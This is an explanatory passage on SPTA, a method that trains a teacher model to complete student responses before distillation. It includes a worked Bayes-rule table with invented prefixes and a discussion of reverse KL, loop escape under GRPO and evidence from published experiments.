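SPTA rewards the teacher for finishing a response, but distillation uses its probabilities to grade the student's next token. An idealised case shows how the two are connected. Suppose that training leaves the teacher writing exactly as before, except that only the continuations with a correct answer remain. By Bayes' rule, each possible next token then has

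new probability = old probability · s / S

where s is the old teacher's chance of finishing correctly after that token and S is its average chance at that prefix. The table works through three invented prefixes with two options each.

| Prefix | Next token | Old probability | Chance of a correct finish | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a mistake | Carry on | 0.90 | 10% | 0.60 |
| | "Wait" | 0.10 | 60% | 0.40 |
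| Before a mistake that the teacher can usually undo | Sound step | 0.70 | 80% | 0.73 |
| | Faulty step | 0.30 | 70% | 0.27 |
| Before a mistake that the teacher can rarely undo | Sound step | 0.70 | 80% | 0.90 |
| | Faulty step | 0.30 | 20% | 0.10 |

Learning to finish student responses therefore improves the teacher's grades, but only where the next token affects the teacher's own chance of success. If a strong teacher can usually undo a mistake, this training does little to lower the probability it assigns to that mistake. The student may be unable to undo the same mistake, so penalizing it matters more for the student than for the teacher. A teacher that could rescue any response would succeed no more often by distinguishing sound steps from faulty ones.

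Even when the grades improve, as with "Wait" in the first example, a student trained with reverse KL benefits little if it almost never writes the token.

R1-Distill-7B provides some evidence that finishing responses and grading them are separate skills. In Li and colleagues' test, it ranked this student's responses fairly well even without adaptation. Poor ranking therefore probably didn't hold the student back, and the gain after adaptation more likely came from better next-token advice. Measuring its ranking of the same student responses before and after adaptation would show whether grading improved as well.

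SPTA can also train the teacher to leave loops, because a continuation that stays in the loop usually earns no reward. If an 8,000-token response starts looping at token 1,000, about 87% of the random cuts fall inside the loop. But GRPO learns only from differences in reward among the eight continuations. If the teacher has a 5% chance of escaping the loop and solving the problem, all eight fail 66% of the time, and the teacher then learns nothing from that prefix.

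The prefixes also come from the student before distillation, when loops may still be rare. Collecting new prefixes partway through would help if distillation makes loops more common. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round with fresh prefixes for the Qwen3-4B pair, and the student improved further. Both models received more training in that round, so the gain may not come from the fresher prefixes.
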